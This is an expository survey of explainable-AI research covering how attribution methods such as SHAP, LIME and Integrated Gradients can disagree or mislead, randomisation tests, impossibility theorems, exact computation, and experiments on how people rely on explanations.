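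Two explanations can disagree even when both describe the model correctly, because the methods behind them may measure different things. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 a year and the bank's score rises with income. Her income lowers her score compared with an average income of 50,000, but raises it compared with no income. Both explanations are correct, but someone who sees only one, without the comparison behind it, could easily misunderstand it. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same fault.

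One response is to train models on which explanation methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of agreement during training. This may reduce confusion for users, but it changes the model, and two explanations that agree can still both be wrong.

Some instability also comes from the models themselves, so better explanation software can't remove it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, and a computer has checked the proof. For example, monthly salary and annual income carry almost the same information, so a bank could train one accurate model that relies mainly on salary and another that relies mainly on annual income. If retraining replaces one with the other, a faithful ranking will change. A ranking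 that stays the same will be wrong for one of the models unless it leaves the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

### Explanations of random networks

Researchers can also test a method without knowing the correct explanation. They replace a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the network has learned, and then explain the network again. In 2018, Adebayo and co-workers used such a test on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an attribution method scores highly. Some maps still looked plausible after randomisation.

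If a saliency map barely changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't depend much on what the network learned, so it must come mainly from the image and the method. A method can pass this test and still be wrong, because a map that changes completely depends on the weights but may still highlight the wrong pixels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also cites later work on text classifiers, in which different random starting weights led to radically different explanations. This is weaker evidence that the explanations are wrong, because networks with different starting weights may work differently once trained. People can also deliberately make an attribution method give a misleading explanation while barely changing the model's predictions.

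The paper extends the argument from saliency maps to most of interpretability research. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran many tests without allowing for chance successes, so it found points in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper cites similar results for AI. Sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights have found features that look meaningful, and circuit searches have produced explanations of random networks.

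To avoid such mistakes, the paper recommends comparing each finding with the results of the same analysis on random networks. If the analysis does at least as well on b of B random networks as on the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Even 20 random networks can give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the lowest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. For many methods, these comparisons take little computation.

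The paper applies this test to linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from Google, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none of them did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random weights still turn different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn by itself that "awful" usually appears in negative reviews.

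Other findings partly held up against the random copies. When probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the model's initial word representations already explained about 45% of the variation, and this share fell to about 38% after the representations passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random layers, so training had added some information about location.

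The probes on BERT correctly showed that the activations contained information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to work out sentiment. This is a different kind of error from an anchor with exceptions, and a higher accuracy score wouldn't reveal it.

The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Comparison with random networks doesn't solve this. In exhaustive studies of toy networks, many incompatible circuits remained even after researchers required them to be both faithful and minimal. So even mechanistic methods, which examine the network's internals, can have this problem. The paper suggests that researchers report all the explanations that fit, or use more targeted interventions to choose between them.

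According to the paper, researchers need evidence that distinguishes between candidate algorithms even if a network implements only one of them, as a proponent of mechanistic interpretability might argue.

### What attributions reveal about nearby inputs

Even an exactly computed attribution may not show how a model responds to a small change in its input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP. They considered questions such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant.

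The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy, one of the properties that define SHAP, with the model's average output over a set of reference inputs as the starting value. For scores φ_j, this means

Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. LIME and plain gradients don't have both properties, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

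The theorem also assumes that the type of model can represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Finally, at least some of the reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is true. Both refer to the model for which the user does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

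specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, and one who always answers "lower" gets 0 and 1. Both totals are 1. No way of using the attribution can guarantee a higher total, which is what the paper means by doing no better than random guessing.

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways. For example, an applicant has an income of 50,000, and the reference income is zero. The table shows how many points three models give for different incomes, and the points change linearly between the listed incomes.

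| Model | Income 0 | 45,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A small raise would help the applicant under model A, hurt her under model B and make no difference under model C. The attribution is zero in all three because it depends only on the difference between the points for 50,000 and for zero. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues choose any model behaviour near the applicant, then adjust the slope of a line farther away to produce any attribution they want.

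Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake by interpreting Shapley values near zero as showing that certain entry requirements had no effect on a measure of survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how badly attributions do on ordinary trained models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, then tested how well the attributions predicted which direction would increase the output and how well they identified features that had a large effect.

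SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. These results are strong evidence against using SHAP scores to advise an applicant on what to change. They don't show that the scores incorrectly divide the difference between her result and the reference among the features.

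*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties. The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. All the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and a gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, though the gradient alone doesn't show how small the change has to be. The proof also doesn't cover a version of SHAP that fills in missing features according to how they depend on the known ones, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

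The most direct alternative is to run the model on nearby inputs. Suppose a bank wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. Assume also that the output never changes faster than the feature. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries would detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms.

A similar test takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten features that can all change at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Answering a question about income alone takes far fewer queries than SHAP often uses to score every feature.

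## Whether an exactly computed attribution answers the right question

Attribution scores estimated from too few samples can be wrong, and more samples will correct them. But even exact scores can mislead a reader who takes them as the answer to a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows this for questions about small changes to an input, and it can also happen when the question is which features guarantee a prediction.

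### A deciding feature with a score of zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) explains the output of a model with two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, for the input (1, 1). The model returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns 3/2 if x₂ is 1 and −1/2 if x₂ is 0.

Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, so {x₁} is an abductive explanation, and it is the only one.

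SHAP's value function averages the output over the features that are not yet known. If all four inputs are equally likely, the averages are:

| Known features | Possible outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Two features have only two possible orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes:

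φ₁ = ½ (1 − 3/4) + ½ (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

φ₂ = ½ (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/4

The feature that secures the prediction scores 0, and the other feature scores 1/4. There is no sampling error in either number.

The score of x₂ can also be any size. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a more general version of the model, in which the outputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. The exact scores are 0 for x₁ and α for x₂. With α = 10, those two outputs are −59 and 21, and x₂ scores 10, although the model still returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1.

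To answer the objection that real models are smoother than this, Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous model with the same fault. But all these models are artificial, so the proofs show that exact scores can mislead, not how often they do so for trained models.

### What the scores measure

A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores correctly answer a different question, which is how to divide the gap between this prediction and the average one among the features. Here the gap is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and the two scores add up to it. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if x₂ is unknown, but lowers it by 1/4 if we already know that x₂ = 1. So x₁ does have an effect, but its score is zero because the increase and the decrease cancel out.

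This is a good defence of the scores but a weaker one of how people use them. Létoffé and colleagues interpret a zero score to mean that the feature has no importance for the prediction, an interpretation they take from early papers that proposed Shapley values for machine learning. Someone who reads the scores that way will draw the wrong conclusion here.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend stating the comparison in the question itself, such as why a rejected loan application scored 0.28 in contrast to the accepted ones. They also warn against summarising the resulting scores too coarsely. Comparing (1, 1) with each possible input separately shows why:

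| Compared with | Output there | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The separate rows show that x₁ matters in both comparisons with inputs where x₁ = 0, which the average hides.

Choosing a single comparison doesn't always help. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. When the input (1, 1) is compared with (0, 0), x₁ again gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets 1.

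The properties that make Shapley values unique don't settle the matter either, because they determine how to divide a total only after someone has chosen the value function. Merrick and Taly conclude that such properties do not guarantee a relevant explanation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, build attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Depending on how they define attributions for these functions, they recover several existing methods.

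### Scores based on guarantees

In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the value function to

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

Game theorists have measured voting power in a similar way since the 1950s, by giving credit to voters who turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Here, a feature gets credit when adding it to a set of fixed features is enough to guarantee the prediction. In the two-feature model, v is 1 for {x₁} and for both features together, and 0 for {x₂} and the empty set. The corrected scores are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when it is in no abductive explanation.

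For a model that returns numbers, the user must also decide how large a change in the output counts. If a change of 0.5 doesn't count, x₂ = 1 also guarantees the prediction, because the output can then only be 1 or 3/2. Both features then score ½. The 2024 paper sets the tolerance at 0.5 but treats 3/2 as a different output, so its scores for this example require a slightly smaller tolerance.

The two kinds of score can also agree on the ranking. In the earlier loan example, the bank refuses anyone with a recent default and anyone with both low income and high debts. Suppose half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the others. For an applicant with all four problems, the exact scores are:

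| Feature | SHAP score for refusal | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Low income | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| High debts | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Short credit history | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP scores add up to 0.375, the difference between this refusal, counted as 1, and the average refusal rate of 0.625. The corrected scores add up to 1 because they divide responsibility for the guarantee.

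### Testing the corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues first tried a simpler change that needs no proofs. They gave the SHAP software a model that returns 1 if the original model's prediction matches its prediction for the case being explained, and 0 otherwise. They tested this on all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees. In 43 cases, ordinary SHAP ranked a feature that was in no abductive explanation above a feature that was in at least one. The modified version never did. But the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's faults, and Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the change does not rule out such errors in other models.

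Marques-Silva and colleagues then built nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders of features. Checking every guarantee with a solver would take too long, so nuSHAP accepts a set of features if a sample of the model's inputs and outputs contains no counterexample. For a fair comparison, it used the same samples as the SHAP software.

They compared the top five features from the two tools on 11 datasets, using 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 MNIST images. The overlap measure gives the most weight to the highest ranks and is 0 when the two lists share no features. The table shows five of the datasets, with SHAP's features ranked by absolute score.

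| Data | Features | Average overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spambase (email) | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Coil2000 (insurance) | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The formula Marques-Silva and colleagues use probably prevents the overlap from reaching 1, though they find it surprising that it never did. If the sum stops after five ranks, identical lists score only 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97. For the iris data, which has four features, the limit is 0.94. The highest overlap they report for iris is 0.94, and two other datasets reached 0.97, so some of the rankings were probably identical.

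The low averages elsewhere show that the two scores often rank features very differently in practice, but not that SHAP's ranking is wrong, because the experiment has no independent standard for judging either tool. Marques-Silva and colleagues write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but also that its explanations are accurate for the data and not necessarily for the model. This limitation matters most for MNIST, where the sample had only about 2,930 images. Many small sets of pixels probably passed the test just because the sample contained no counterexample.

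### Correlated features

SHAP's value function also has to specify what happens to unknown features when they are correlated with the known ones. A marginal value function, also called interventional, draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. A conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

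For example, suppose a bank's model gives 10 points for a high income and ignores where the applicant lives. Half of all applicants have a high income and half live in a wealthy district, but 80% of those in the district have a high income. For an applicant with both features, the exact results are:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average with nothing known | 5 | 5 |
| Average with high income known | 10 | 10 |
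| Average with district known | 5 | 8 |
| Points with both known | 10 | 10 |
| **Score of income** | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Score of district** | 0 | 1.5 |

The marginal scores better show which features the model uses, and the conditional scores better show what we can learn from each feature about the applicant's points, even if the model never uses it. An auditor who sees the conditional score of 1.5 might wrongly conclude that the model takes the district into account, while one who sees only the marginal score of 0 might miss that people from the district tend to score higher.

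The marginal method can run the model on combinations of features that never occur, where its output may be meaningless. The conditional method avoids this but needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, typically compute marginal scores, although SHAP was originally conditional. The two methods agree when the features are independent, as in Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature model, so switching between them would not fix the problem in that example.

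### Where exact computation is feasible

Exact Shapley values can be as hard to compute as the model's average output. For a yes/no model, that average is the share of inputs that get a "yes", so computing it requires counting them. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that exact scores take polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees if the features are independent. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations, the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

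Marzouk and colleagues showed that the choice of value function can determine whether attribution scores are easy or hard to compute. For decision trees, linear regression and regression models that add up the outputs of many trees, marginal scores take polynomial time to compute even when the features are correlated in fairly complicated ways. Conditional scores for the same models are NP-hard to compute when the averages come from a dataset. Marginal scores are also hard to compute if the trees vote on a class instead of adding up their outputs. For neural networks, scores are hard to compute even when all missing features take their values from a single reference input.

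Trees allow a shortcut because the output is a sum over leaves, and an input reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path to it. Software can therefore compute the scores for each leaf and add them up. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for several other types of model with a special structure, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

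Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, exploit a structure in which every feature multiplies the output by some factor. Many models of survival have this form. If smoking doubles a risk and diabetes triples it, a smoker with diabetes has six times the risk. For factors u₁ to u_d, the exact Shapley value is

φ_i = (u_i − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏_(j≠i) (1 − t + t·u_j) dt

For smoking, the integral of 1 + 2t from 0 to 1 is 2, and u_i − 1 is 1, so the score is their product, 2. Diabetes gets 3, and the two scores add up to 5, the full increase from 1 to 6.

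The integral replaces the sum over all sets of features. The function inside it is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can compute the integral exactly as a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at about d/2 points. The smoking example needs only one point, t = ½, where 1 + 2t equals 2, the value of the integral.

Mohammadi and colleagues applied this to a survival model with 396,065 features. An exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. When they allowed an error of up to one millionth in each score, the method calculated in advance that it needed fewer points, and the average time fell to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee doesn't cover the computer's rounding errors or the error from using a limited set of reference cases to represent a whole population.

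The scale of the output also matters. Logistic regression's predicted probabilities are hard to explain exactly, but its odds have the product form and its log-odds are a simple sum. A bank could therefore easily compute exact scores for the log-odds, but an applicant could not learn from them how many percentage points each feature added to her risk of default.

For neural networks without such a structure, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the exact score. Its algorithm groups many sets of features together and uses neural network verification to bound how much adding one feature can change the output for any set in the group. It then splits the groups to tighten the bounds.

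In the two-feature model, adding x₁ changes the average by between −1/4 and 1/4, so the score lies in that range. Splitting the group into the empty set and {x₂} gives changes of exactly 1/4 and −1/4, which average to 0. The algorithm can handle far larger problems than earlier exact methods for neural networks, but still takes exponential time in the worst case. Boetius and colleagues also see it as a way to test faster estimators against correct values.

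Corrected scores can be harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. In 2026, they still described exact computation of the corrected scores as an open research topic.

### What more computing power can repair

More computing power can reduce sampling error, tighten bounds and extend exact methods to larger models. In the two-feature model, a single random order gives x₁ a score of either 1/4 or −1/4, and averaging 10,000 orders reduces the typical error to 0.0025. But the estimate converges to zero, which Létoffé and colleagues consider a misleading score.

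With a faster computer, a bank could also answer several questions about the same prediction. It could compare a refused applicant separately with accepted applicants and with the average applicant, then check which features guarantee the refusal. This would help only if the bank gave the applicant each answer separately and said which question it addressed.

Conditional scores are limited by data as well as by computation. Thirty yes/no features have more than a billion combinations, and a bank with a million past applicants has seen less than 0.1% of them. It has to make assumptions about the rest, however fast its computers are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and recommends that researchers report their value function and reference along with the scores.

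## What people understand from explanations

An explanation can be completely accurate and still not help its reader. After reading one, a loan officer might feel better informed, predict the model's decision on the next applicant more accurately, or make better lending decisions. Experiments show that one of these can improve without the others.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

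Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of research papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or a "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested their method on people and 109 had not. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the total. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.)

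The true share of papers with human tests is probably higher. The search for these tests covered only titles and abstracts, and required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test" or "interview". It left out "user study" and "participants", both common in such papers. Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without reading them.

They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and co-workers of 300 papers from leading conferences, of which one in five included a test with users. That is nearly 30 times the 0.7% figure.

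Many of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation.

### LIME's experiments with people

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model near it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with human participants, who in the first experiment chose between two classifiers that sort texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The original classifier was trained on newsgroup posts, including their headers, and the other on a cleaned version of the same posts. The original treated "Posting" as a sign of atheism because 99% of the training posts with that word were in the atheism group.

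| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Participants recruited online saw explanations of up to six words for each of six documents, then picked the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. The experiment compared LIME with a simpler method, and random documents with representative ones, with 100 people for each of the four combinations. All four groups were good at picking the classifier trained on cleaned data, and the group with LIME and representative documents did best. Someone who chose by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the wrong classifier. No group worked without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations added to what people could learn from the documents.

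In the second experiment, ten people read LIME's explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier for each person and showed each new version to five more people. After another such round they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants were not machine learning experts and never saw those pages. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

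In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions for ten photographs, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no control group, so some students might have changed their minds just from looking again. But the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the explanations highlighted the snow.

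These experiments are good evidence that a rough explanation can help people find a fault that shows up as an out-of-place word or image patch. They did not test whether explanations make people distrust a sound model, or whether people can find a fault that lies in a combination of features.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a fault of that second kind. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression model.

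In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some participants had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula and the other half saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all four conditions, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation. A fifth group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without the formula. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

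Seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting a large mistake in its prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median.

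The formula was the model itself, so approximation can't explain this failure. These participants saw the whole model and were less likely to allow for what it left out, whereas Rudin expects a judge to notice at once when a readable model leaves out something important. But the participants were lay people doing a short online task, and a judge who used the same model every day might do better.

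In both experiments, people who saw the longer formula, with all eight coefficients, were worse at predicting the model's output than the other groups, including those who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

A global approximation of a model can sometimes be more useful than a local one, even if it is cruder. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes an experiment by Arora and co-workers in which people edited hotel reviews to lower the language model BERT's confidence in its classification without changing the reviews' meaning to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help them, but the weights of a single linear model that approximated BERT on all reviews did. This may be because a local explanation covers only the words already in the review, whereas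 an editor also needs to know how replacement words would affect the classification.

### Making better decisions

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies in which people chose between options with or without help from AI. Its effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

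| Comparison | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a random person with the AI's answer and an explanation does better than a random person without help about 64% of the time. An effect of 0.09 means that someone with explanations does better than someone with only the AI's answer about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer. The 0.09 estimate may also be too high, since the better studies found a smaller effect that could be zero.

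The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the prediction. Most of the studies used post hoc methods, so the meta-analysis can't show whether exact explanations would work better. It also left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, and it did not measure speed or learning.

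### Following wrong advice

Explanations could produce a small average benefit just by making people follow the AI more often. Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 loan applicants correctly, and explanations make loan officers follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. The officers then get four more cases right and one more wrong, a net gain of three. If the AI were right only half the time, there would be no net gain.

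*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately. The increase was 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each type of input. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

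In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction were fairly good at relying on it more when it was right. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs replication.

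The format of an explanation also matters, and its effect depends on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI was wrong, people without AI experience switched in 73.3% of cases if the explanation was text. People with experience switched in 36.9% of cases with text but 59.0% with bar charts. A bank that tested explanations only on its data scientists could therefore choose a format that misleads its branch staff.

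### What helps people reject wrong advice

Drawing attention to unusual cases seems to help people correct a model's mistakes. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out apartments with odd layouts, and the harm from showing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, in which everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. They may have noticed the odd layouts before the formula could distract them.

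Feedback may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-workers. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This is a harder standard than Haag's, because the AI alone often beats people who use it.

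When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, a person and a model working together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both explanations and feedback after each case, the effect was 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. Perhaps people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations go with mistakes.

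This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those 10 may have differed from the rest in other ways. A negative effect can also mean that people rejected good advice. Lenders would also find the remedy hard to apply, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and usually never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

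Whether explanations help also depends on the reader and the type of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025) studied cases in which the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Local explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but increased it among those who scored high. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question the AI when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one. A bank might therefore do better to show its staff when two explanation methods disagree.

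Explanations that respond to the user's questions may be more promising than any fixed format. According to Afroogh and colleagues, Hoffman reviewed 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021 and found that interactive explanations contributed most to users' understanding but that developers used them least.

### Feeling informed

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer, and 48.8% with both the answer and the explanation, while their confidence rose. They knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by always accepting its answer. The reported statistics suggest a small sample of about 27 people.

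Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in their first experiment. People shown the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-feature model, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was much smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

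People's reports of how much they rely on AI also match their behaviour only partly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people felt they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice. Felt reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People tended to report more reliance if they used the AI's explanations and less if they used the underlying evidence.

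*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, which reviews 229 studies, finds that researchers often measure reliance by what people do but usually measure trust by asking them, and that there are few standard questions for doing so. This is a problem because a company could truthfully report that users trust its model more with explanations, even if the explanations have not made them any better at spotting the model's errors.

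### Whether people can read precise explanations

Searches found no user studies of abductive explanations or circuit diagrams, though some may exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of exact statements.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about how things change over time. The rules controlled an agent in a capture-the-flag game. The 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, judged whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on valid rules and less accurate on invalid ones.

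Readers of an abductive explanation have less to do, because a solver has already checked that it is true. They still have to understand what it guarantees, which can be difficult even if every word is clear. Explanations of images can contain hundreds of pixels, but software can highlight them so that people don't have to read them one by one. The greater risk is that someone who sees part of a stop sign highlighted will not realise that the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the other pixels.

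Guaranteed explanations of tabular data are much shorter than those of images, often with fewer than ten features. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that longer and more complex logical explanations took people more time and left them less satisfied, but had little effect on how many questions they answered correctly. A loan officer could therefore probably understand an explanation with nine features, given enough time, but we can't assume the same for one with hundreds of pixels.

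The kind of complexity in an explanation affects how quickly people can read it, as well as the amount. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments in which new concepts slowed readers significantly in both subject areas tested, but repeated variables had no significant effect in either. This suggests that circuit diagrams are slow to read, because they consist largely of new concepts. To follow the circuit for indirect object identification, for example, a reader has to learn what an attention head is and what seven classes of heads do.

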